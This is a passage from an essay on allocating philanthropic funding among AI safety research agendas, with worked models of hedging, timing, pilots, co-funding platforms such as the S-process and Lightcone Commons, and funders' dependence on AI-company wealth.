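Funding can add to the delay. An incomplete tally of public grants up to mid-2026 contains only about $1 million specifically for interpretability, although the number of papers a year on its main techniques rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. The tally leaves out what AI companies spend on their own teams, and some funders record such grants under broader headings. Its first grants specifically for testing models for dangerous abilities date from 2024, two years after the first specialist organisation began work. From 2024 onwards it contains almost $97 million for this testing, mostly from governments. Money for AI governance, by contrast, grew ahead of the research. A funder who waits for a technical framing to become popular should therefore expect to lose a couple of years before the lead time starts.

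### Earlier work on timing

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked which kinds of work should come first when a danger is decades away. He argued that people see the distant future less clearly, so early research may address the wrong danger, or the right danger in the wrong way. He thought it plausible that research on specific problems in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. But changing a field's direction does more good the sooner it happens, and so does recruiting people who will recruit others. Some research also has serial depth, meaning each stage must finish before the next can begin, so extra staff cannot make up for a late start.

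Ord concluded that the following decade should go mainly to building up the field and choosing its direction, and that most research on specific risks should come afterwards. He relied on surveys whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. That decade is now over, so by his own reasoning the balance should have shifted towards direct research.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to prepare for AI arriving early even if that is unlikely. If AI comes soon, today's researchers will have done most of the work on the problem, so each of them matters more than if it comes late and many other people have had time to contribute.

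His model compares S, in which AI arrives within 20 years, with L, in which it arrives 20 to 70 years from now. He again assumed logarithmic returns, so one more unit of effort adds an amount proportional to 1/r, where r is the total effort. The value of extra work on S relative to extra work on L is then

[p(S)/p(L)] × [n(S)/n(L)] × [r(L)/r(S)]

where p is the probability of each case and n measures how relevant today's work will turn out to be. He asked colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which makes work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable, even though they thought early arrival much less likely. The result is fragile. Estimates of the last ratio ran from 1.4 to 30, and putting those two figures into the formula gives anything from 0.5 to 9.9.

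A second model assumed that work on a problem attracts more work on it, and under that assumption the later case was about one and a half times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the right answer to be somewhere between the two models. The first model gives a funder choosing among framings a reason not to fund slow agendas, since they pay off only if AI comes late, when others will have had time to contribute. The second gives a reason to fund them, because a few people working on C today might attract enough others to form a field.

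*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how fast funders should spend when unspent money earns a return, research can lose its relevance as AI changes, and nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive. In the model, if the median arrival date is 2030 and the problem is hard, funders should spend about 35% of their capital a year, or $10.5 million for the funder with $30 million. If the date is 2040, the figure drops to about 8%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders were actually spending 3% or less. The results depend on inputs they guessed, and they encouraged readers to substitute their own.

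They also considered a late warning that AI is about to arrive. Being able to spend a tenth of the money during a six-month warning raised the whole plan's value by 36%. Surprisingly, expecting a warning also made it better to spend faster beforehand. So the possibility of a warning is a poor reason to hold money back, though a funder would need to know in advance which agendas could use money at such short notice.

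### Two conclusions from a short deadline

People who expect powerful AI soon draw opposite conclusions about hedging. Some want to concentrate funding on research that can finish in time. Cotton-Barratt thought that if AI arrives early, it might be better to make definite assumptions about what it will be like and solve the problem for some cases than to seek a solution for every case. On this view, a funder with two years should choose the most plausible assumptions and fund work that depends only on them.

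Others want to diversify because there won't be time to correct a wrong bet. A patient funder could give the first $10 million to A and wait to see whether A is right. If it is, A also gets the other $20 million, and if not, B and C share it. If the test were certain to work, this plan would have a 0.591 chance of success. A hurried funder can't rely on such a test and must fund B from the start.

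So the patient funder's first grants are less diverse than the hurried funder's. But the hurried funder has no reason to hedge beyond the split of $19.5 million, $9.3 million and $1.2 million, because that split already assumes that nobody learns anything along the way. A short deadline is a reason to hedge now instead of later, but only among agendas that can finish in time.

When the alternatives to A are slow, the two conclusions conflict and the arithmetic favours concentration. If only C is slow, they hardly conflict. Halving only C's weight moves its $1.2 million to A and B and lowers the overall chance of success by less than 0.1 percentage points.

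A framing may be more likely to be right if AI arrives late, which helps slow agendas. AI built next year will probably resemble today's, but AI built in 2045 may not, and some theoretical work is meant for that case. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, C's results are useful only if AI arrives late, and the funder's credence in C is 0.1 if AI comes early and 0.3 if it comes late. The average credence is still 0.2, but C's weight is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If B's weight is also 0.15 and A's is 0.5, C gets $2.0 million, more than it got before the calculation included the deadline. Multiplying the average credence by the overall chance of finishing in time would have given C a weight of 0.1 and no money.

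In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, Ord argued that nobody should plan for a single date. His median for AI that transforms the world was 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a hundred. He saw about a one in five chance of it within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its value. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years, it would still be the best about half the time after accounting for the chance that such AI arrives first. His examples of such options included starting a research field and doing foundational research.

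Ord thought governments and academics should prepare more for the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He suspected that people already working on AI risk were no longer just hedging against early arrival but betting on it. His estimates predate METR's report, but he had not changed his general view by August, when he said in the interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He wanted a portfolio that would be useful whether AGI came the next year or after 2040. A funder who finds both Ord and the AI Futures Project credible has good reason to keep funding some slow research, though deciding how much is harder.

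### Learning before committing

So far the funder with $30 million has had to divide the whole budget at once. Suppose instead that it first spends $2 million on each framing, and that these pilots have a one in four chance of revealing which framing is right. If they do, the remaining $24 million goes to that framing, which then has $26 million and a 0.728 chance of success. If they reveal nothing, the funder ends up with $19.1 million in A, $8.9 million in B and $2 million in C, for a 0.434 chance. Overall, the chance of success is

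0.25 × 0.728 + 0.75 × 0.434 = 0.508

compared with 0.435 for the best split without learning. That gain of 7.3 percentage points is larger than the 4.6 points that hedging added in the first place. The pilots are also almost free. If they reveal nothing, the only difference from the original plan is that C has received $0.8 million more, which lowers the chance of success by about a fiftieth of a percentage point.

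Ord made a similar point in 2014. He wanted most specific research to wait, but made an exception for early studies that would help the field decide where to go next.

Suppose, however, that the pilots last a year and the funder holds back the other $24 million until they finish. If AI arrives too soon for the later money to help, only the pilots can contribute, and the chance of success is less than 10%. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of AI arriving that soon is below about 18%. Ord's estimate is well below that. The AI Futures Project's lowest figure for AI that beats top experts before 2028 is 35%, so on its forecasts a one-year wait is not worthwhile.

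A funder can reduce this risk by giving A another $10 million immediately. If there is enough time, the chance of success is then 0.486, so the plan keeps about two thirds of the gain from learning. It is worthwhile as long as the chance of being too late is below 24%.

The early results must also distinguish between the framings, which OpenMind's successes could not do. A misleading result could be worse than none. Putting all the remaining money on the framing that the pilots appear to identify as right beats ignoring the result only if such results are right more than about 54% of the time. And if an agenda needs $8 million before it produces anything, a $2 million pilot probably won't settle much. A pilot might be more useful if it tested only a prediction on which two framings disagree.

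Finally, the funder has to be willing to stop grants. If the pilots show that B is right, A's researchers will lose most of the money they expected, and they will have arguments, some perhaps good, for why the result doesn't count. A funder who acts on the evidence only half the time gets half the gain, about 3.7 points, which is less than hedging added. Agreeing beforehand on what result would end a grant makes it harder to explain the result away, and paying the grant in stages makes stopping a normal outcome rather than a punishment.

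### Letting an agenda lapse

Research funding is easier to stop than to restart. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, promising it a fifth of the company's computing power over four years, and disbanded it in May 2024 after its two leaders left. Researchers had to rebuild parts of its programme elsewhere. When FTX collapsed in 2022, its Future Fund stopped paying grants, and some grantees had to return money. No one had shown in either case that the research was on the wrong track.

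A funder who stops supporting a framing may want to fund it again later. Anyone who dropped reinforcement learning in 2022, when it looked unpromising, would have needed reinforcement learning skills again within a few years.

Suppose the funder has narrowed its support to A and is deciding whether to keep B's last few researchers for another year. Keeping them would cost $1 million, and rebuilding the team from nothing would cost $8 million. Counting only money, the funder should keep them if the chance of needing B within the year is above one in eight. If the year brings another one in four chance of learning which framing is right, and the funder's credence in B is 0.3, the chance of needing B is only 0.25 × 0.3 = 7.5%, so the funder should let them go.

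The delay in rebuilding B's team changes the answer. If rebuilding would halve B's chance of finishing in time, letting the team lapse lowers the overall chance of success by about 2.7 percentage points (7.5% of half of 0.73). Taking $1 million from A lowers it by only about 0.6 points, so keeping the team is the better choice. This no longer holds if the chance of learning which framing is right falls to about one in twenty, because a reserve team has no value if the funder never learns that it is needed.

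Paying people to stay doesn't keep their knowledge current. In Cook and Corlouer's model, research can lose value as AI changes, and a small team that stops running experiments on new models could be out of date within a year or two. The team may also break up before then, because its members can often earn far more at an AI company, and a one-year grant to wait for evidence that may never come gives them little reason to stay.

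## What the other funders are doing

A funder who drops B does little harm if another funder keeps B's team employed. Success depends on each framing's total funding, so one funder can give all its money to a single framing while the field as a whole stays diversified.

Suppose other funders have given $40 million to A, $5 million to B and nothing to C, and a newcomer with the usual credences has $5 million to give. If nobody else were giving, the newcomer would fund only A, since hedging is worthwhile only for budgets above $10.2 million. But the $40 million already given to A provides most of the benefit that funding can bring there. The next million would raise the overall chance of success by about 0.3 percentage points if spent on A, 1.2 if spent on B and 1.0 if spent on C.

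The newcomer therefore starts with B. Once B has received $3.1 million, the next dollar would do as much good in C as in B, so the two split the remaining $1.9 million equally. B ends up with about $4.1 million, C with $0.9 million and A with nothing. This raises the field's chance of success by 5.2 percentage points, from 0.499 to 0.551. Giving all $5 million to A would have added 1.5 points, and dividing it in proportion to the credences would have added 3.5.

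The other funders may know something the newcomer doesn't, in which case their enthusiasm for A is evidence that A is right. That evidence would have to be strong to change the plan. If the newcomer keeps its credences in B and C in the same ratio, the next dollar is best spent on A only when its credence in A passes about 78%.

Funding from others can also help an agenda reach its minimum viable scale. If each framing needs $8 million before it produces anything, giving $0.9 million to C is a waste, but giving the full $5 million to B brings its total to $10 million, which is above the threshold.

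A new funder should also count what AI companies spend. Their safety teams mostly study the kind of model their employers build, so a framing that looks short of philanthropic money may already have plenty of company money.

### Waiting for someone else to pay

Gap-filling works best for whoever gives last. According to Lightcone Commons, a new platform for sharing grants, donors would rather go last because when others pay for shared priorities, they have more money left for the things only they care about. Investors, by contrast, want to be first into a good company because early money buys the most equity.

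Suppose two funders have $1 million each. Both think a shared project costing $1 million would add 2 percentage points to the chance of success. Each also has a favourite project of the same cost, which it thinks would add 2.2 points but the other thinks would add nothing. If they act alone, each funds its favourite and gains 2.2 points by its own estimate, and the shared project gets no money. If they split the cost of the shared project and put the rest into their favourites, each gains 2 + 1.1 = 3.1 points by its own estimate.

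If the favourites were worth only 1.5 points, each funder would pay for the shared project rather than see it fail, but would prefer that the other pay. Both would then have a reason to delay, and the research team might run out of money in the meantime.

Grants can also displace other grants. Suppose B's existing funder sees the newcomer's gift and moves $3 million from B to A. The newcomer's $5 million then adds only 3.1 percentage points instead of 5.2. An evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that evaluators pay too little attention to this. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Tuna and Moskovitz supply most of Coefficient Giving's money, fully funds some organisations and is often happy for other donors not to give to them. A donation to one of these organisations mostly frees up Good Ventures' money. That does no harm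 if Good Ventures spends the money as well as the donor would have, but it defeats the purpose of being a separate funder.

Several newcomers may also try to fill the same gap. If four of them, each with $5 million, follow the calculation above without consulting one another, B gets too much money and C too little, and the field's chance of success is 0.7 percentage points lower than if they had planned together. With ten newcomers, it is just over 3 points lower. Crowding is therefore a small problem until the uncoordinated money is large compared with the gap.

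### Why nobody has filled the gap

A framing may lack money because other funders examined the work and thought it would do harm. Suppose a project would lower the chance of success by 1 percentage point, and each funder's estimate of that effect has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 point. A single funder has a 16% chance of mistaking the project for a good one. If five funders judge it independently and any of them can pay for it, the chance that at least one will is 58%. With ten funders, it is 82%. The funder who pays is likely to be the one who most overestimated the project's value. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

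The remedy is to treat other funders' refusals as evidence. Suppose projects are equally likely to add or subtract one point of value, and each funder judges good and bad projects alike correctly 84% of the time. A newcomer who likes a project should be 84% confident that it is good. After learning that one equally competent funder considered the project and refused it, the newcomer's confidence should return to 50%.

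A missing grant is much weaker evidence against a project than a refusal, because the other funder may never have considered it. If there is only a one in four chance that the funder did, the newcomer's confidence should fall only from 84% to 81%. The newcomer could call the funder to find out which case applies.

Most gaps in AI safety probably exist because nobody has applied for funding to fill them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025), Luke Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, wrote that Coefficient and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to fund. His examples included policy work in neglected countries and better specifications of how AI models should behave.

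Some gaps reflect the largest funder's circumstances. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* says that Good Ventures is badly placed to support some areas and organisations. Partly for this reason, Coefficient says it can typically point other donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. Coefficient has an incentive to make these grants sound good because it wants to recruit donors, but the range is plausible. In the example, the newcomer's first dollar does about 3.5 times as much good in B as in A, which is within that range.

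Neither explanation fits an unpopular framing very well. A grantmaker who has read a theorist's proposal and thinks the framing is wrong has made a judgement, and the newcomer should ask the reason for it. If the grantmaker expects the work to fail, a newcomer who is more confident in the framing can reasonably go ahead, but the unilateralist's curse applies in full if the objection is that the work will speed up dangerous AI.

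### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses software to handle disagreement between evaluators. Its S-process, short for simulation process, calculates how money would flow under many possible ways of delegating to the evaluators. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a round with one funder, Jaan Tallinn, and twelve evaluators.

Each evaluator draws a curve for each application they assess, showing how much good another dollar would do as the grant grows. In the basic version, the evaluator sets the value of the first dollar, the sum at which more money becomes useless, and how the curve bends in between. The funder then draws the same kind of curve for each evaluator. The software allocates $1,000 at a time. It passes each $1,000 to the evaluator whose next dollar the funder values most, and then to the application whose next dollar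 that evaluator values most. It updates every curve and repeats until the money runs out. In 2025, Tallinn could make final adjustments.

Suppose a funder trusts two evaluators equally and gives them $1 million each. Ann values the first dollar to a project in B at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls steadily to zero at $2 million. She values the first dollar to a project in A at 6, falling steadily to zero at $6 million. Ben values B as Ann does but thinks A is worthless. On her own, Ann would give about $830,000 to B and $170,000 to A. But Ben is also funding B, and once each of them has given it $400,000, Ann values the next dollar to B no more than the first dollar to A, so her remaining $600,000 goes to A. The software makes this adjustment, so neither evaluator has to guess what the other will do.

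Ann could still gain by pretending to dislike B. Ben would then pay for B alone, each project would get $1 million, and the result would be about 4% better by Ann's true curves. This is a milder form of the waiting game, though the evaluators discuss their curves with one another and might notice the pretense.

A project can receive a funding recommendation with only one enthusiastic evaluator. In the 2025 round, evaluators recommended $1,014,000 for Principles of Intelligence, a nonprofit that supports alignment researchers from other disciplines. Of this, $1,002,000 came from the Freedom Track, $12,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Fairness Track. A simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves also allocated it nothing. Relying on a few enthusiasts leaves the process open to the unilateralist's curse.

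The software has not allowed curves to rise, which keeps the arithmetic simple but rules out thresholds. For example, an evaluator who thinks C needs $8 million before it produces anything cannot draw such a curve.

Much also depends on how evaluators use the tools. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes an evaluator whose curves at first implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. The evaluator changed them after an objection, although a commenter, possibly the same evaluator, thought the figure made more sense in context. The organisation running the process replied that evaluators had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. The critic still guessed that the grants achieve more than half of what a better system could achieve with the same money.

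The biggest drawback for other funders is that they can't predict the results. Decisions take about five months, and the fund settles how to divide the money between evaluators only at the end. The fund expected its 2026 Freedom Track to direct $2 million to $4 million, but according to the *AI safety funder bulletin* it directed $31.2 million. A donor trying to fill gaps that spring could have misjudged the track's total by tens of millions of dollars.

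### Lightcone Commons

In July 2026, Oliver Habryka launched a successor that tries to address the waiting game directly. In the system Habryka (2026) describes in *Lightcone Commons*, evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them, and funders rank projects, evaluators or both. When several funders want the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round.

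Suppose a funder with $10 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and one with $5 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their funds, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller pays about $33,300. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

The rule still rewards some concealment. If both funders want a $300,000 project, the larger pays $200,000. If it makes half its grants privately and brings only $5 million to the round, it pays only $150,000. Lightcone Commons admits that the algorithm isn't perfect but considers it good enough.

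Funders can read all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing anything, and can leave at any time. This makes it easy to join, but also easy to let others pay. To limit this, everyone can revise their plans when one funder changes theirs, and the round ends only when all of them approve the result. They must then pay within two months or lose the right to take part again. Tallinn also offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other funders brought another $10 million. This discourages waiting, because a donor who holds back may lose Tallinn's money as well.

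Funders pay an extra 3% of their grants to the platform and 2% to the evaluators, with discounts for large sums. Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, but by November Lightcone Commons expected about $45 million and had confirmed fifteen evaluators. If all the money went through them at the full rate, they would earn an average of $60,000 each. That pays for serious work, but it also gives evaluators a reason to recommend what funders already like. The funders have decided the first grants, which include $275,000 for Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company.

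No funder or evaluator on the platform can block another's grant. Habryka wants people who strongly disagree to be able to jointly fund what they do agree on. An evaluator who thinks a project is dangerous can argue against it, but that helps only if the project's supporters listen. Similarly, the Survival and Flourishing Fund created a panel of nine outside organisations in 2026 to give non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants.

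Both systems also let trusted people make fast grants on their own and refill their budgets if later evaluators approve. A reader of *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* pointed out that this can encourage harmful grants. If the worst score a project can get is zero, a funder risks nothing by backing one that does harm on average but has, say, a 10% chance of looking brilliant afterwards.

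### Co-funding, regranting and public records

Funders can also share costs without any special software. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of the research organisation's expansion from 15 researchers to more than 30: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the AI companies' AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI expects this variety of funders to protect its independence and help it survive if one leaves.

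The protection depends on how much each funder gives. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, about 3% of the total, and most of it was a promise to match other people's donations. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology itself began with a large grant from Open Philanthropy. The five funders may therefore offer much less security than five equal and unconnected donors would.

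Co-funding also suits organisations that many people already like. A theorist whose framing appeals to one grantmaker in thirty will struggle to find five backers, so a regrantor who can act alone suits them better. On Manifund, a platform that hosts regrantors, Lyptus Research had raised $150,000, all of it from Joel Becker. Becker said his view of the team was "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues", so even a sole backer may be acting on a shared opinion.

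All these methods work better if funders know where money has already gone. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that every funder now maps the field separately and every applicant repeats the same pitch to each one, and it proposes a shared public database. Manifund's *Trace* already collects records of AI safety grants from public sources.

Such records have large gaps. The *AI safety funder bulletin* reported in November that Coefficient's public database still left out its $160 million grant to Resolution. *Trace* itemises only 9% of the estimated giving of one fund that specialises in urgent grants. If B had received another $8 million that the newcomer in the example didn't know about, nearly all of the $5 million should have gone to C. Following the original plan would then lose about a seventh of the good the money could have done. That loss is tolerable, but an unrecorded grant the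 size of Resolution's would cause a far larger one.

### How concentrated the money is

The *AI safety funder bulletin* gives expected 2026 totals for thirteen funders, and Coefficient accounts for about 54% of the sum. Its share was 72% in 2025 among the funders with figures for that year. Both shares are rough because some grants appear under two funders. Funding is about as concentrated in the 2026 totals as it would be with three equal funders, and in the 2025 totals as it would be with slightly under two (calculated as 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares).

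Concentration does little harm if the smaller funders respond to it. Suppose the field has $50 million and its largest funder spends its whole budget on A. The best split of the $50 million would have a 0.595 chance of success.

| Largest funder's share, all on A | Chance of success if the others fill the gaps | Chance of success if the others copy it |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.595 | 0.459 |
| 72% | 0.572 | 0.459 |
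| 90% | 0.514 | 0.459 |

The largest funder, which has 54% of the money, can ignore B and C with almost no loss to the field, as long as the other funders don't ignore them too. If they do, the field loses almost 14 percentage points.

The number of donors can also differ from the number of people making judgements. Besides backing Coefficient, Moskovitz supplies $29.0 million of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and part of Lightcone Commons' first round. Tallinn supplies the rest of that main round and was the largest funder on Lightcone's original list. Three of the thirteen funders therefore rely on one or both of these donors. But people who disagree with Coefficient's staff distribute some of Moskovitz's money, so a project that Coefficient rejects may still get some of it. This would not protect grantees if his wealth or interest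 declined.

### Money that depends on AI companies

The next wave of funding may come from more donors, but all of it may come from AI wealth. Alexander Berger expects that wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan reports that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) cites a similar estimate of at least $37 billion by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Both figures cover giving to all causes. If Ransohoff is right, 80,000 Hours thinks AI safety could receive as much each year as it had received in total by the middle of 2026. That would be at most about an eighth of the new money.

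Anthropic went public in November. Its charitable commitments consist of shares in a company fund, shares that employees have pledged and the company's matching shares. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) values them at about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at $87.64 a few days later. The $12 billion difference is about twelve times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. The founders' separate pledges, worth $112 billion at the offering price, aren't legally binding, and the founders can't sell most of their shares for months.

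Other funders have the same exposure. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mainly its stake in OpenAI. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce several budgets at once, and minor framings would lose the largest share of their funding. If the field's total dropped from $50 million to $25 million, the best split would cut A from $26.2 million to $17.6 million and C from $7.9 million to nothing.

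There is also an advantage, because AI companies will tend to be worth most when AI is advancing quickly, which is when alignment research is most urgent. But the link is loose, since higher interest rates or a failed product could lower share prices while the companies' research continued.

Donors' exposure to AI shares is most awkward for people who want to stop AI development. A successful campaign for a halt would probably destroy much of the wealth that these donors had hoped to spend on making AI safe. They may be sincere about safety and still find reasons to prefer research over campaigning for a halt.

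Some funders have tried to separate themselves from AI companies. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so they would not profit personally. By default, Coefficient and Good Ventures donate any equity from their own investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. These steps remove a personal motive, but a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares still has less to give when they fall. The Astralis Foundation goes further. It takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and it has more than a dozen donors, none of whom dominates. It plans to distribute about $100 million in 2026, so a funder can reach a useful size under those restrictions.

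### Separate funders, shared advice

Funders with separate money may still rely on the same people for advice. Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some with billions of dollars to give, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Hazell says a grantmaker's job ordinarily includes talking to other funders' staff and writing memos that shape the wider field's views.

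The evaluators overlap as well. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024 and 2025 and now does so for Lightcone Commons. Soares also evaluated grants for the fund in 2025, and the fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists Scott Alexander as an evaluator. Both are now on Lightcone's list of evaluators, along with Ngo and the head of the Transformative AI Fund. These people disagree about a great deal, so the overlap is less worrying than if they all shared one framing. Still, a project they all dislike could lose its chance with several funders at once.

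A newcomer who sees thirteen funders ignore C should therefore give this less weight than thirteen independent judgments. If the errors of any two funders have a correlation of 0.5, all thirteen together provide only about as much evidence as two independent judges.

Shared judgement reduces the unilateralist's curse. If five funders all rely on one adviser, the chance that at least one pays for a harmful project falls from 58% to 16%. But 16% of the time, the adviser would also turn down a project that adds a percentage point, whereas five independent funders would all reject it only about once in 10,000 times. Independent judgement is therefore most valuable for research that might merely fail, such as a theorist's work on an unpopular framing. Shared advice is safer for experiments that could make AI more dangerous.

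A funder can keep some independence and still learn from other funders by writing down its own estimate before reading theirs, then asking them specifically about harm. This takes some discipline on Lightcone Commons, where everyone can see evaluators' rankings by default.
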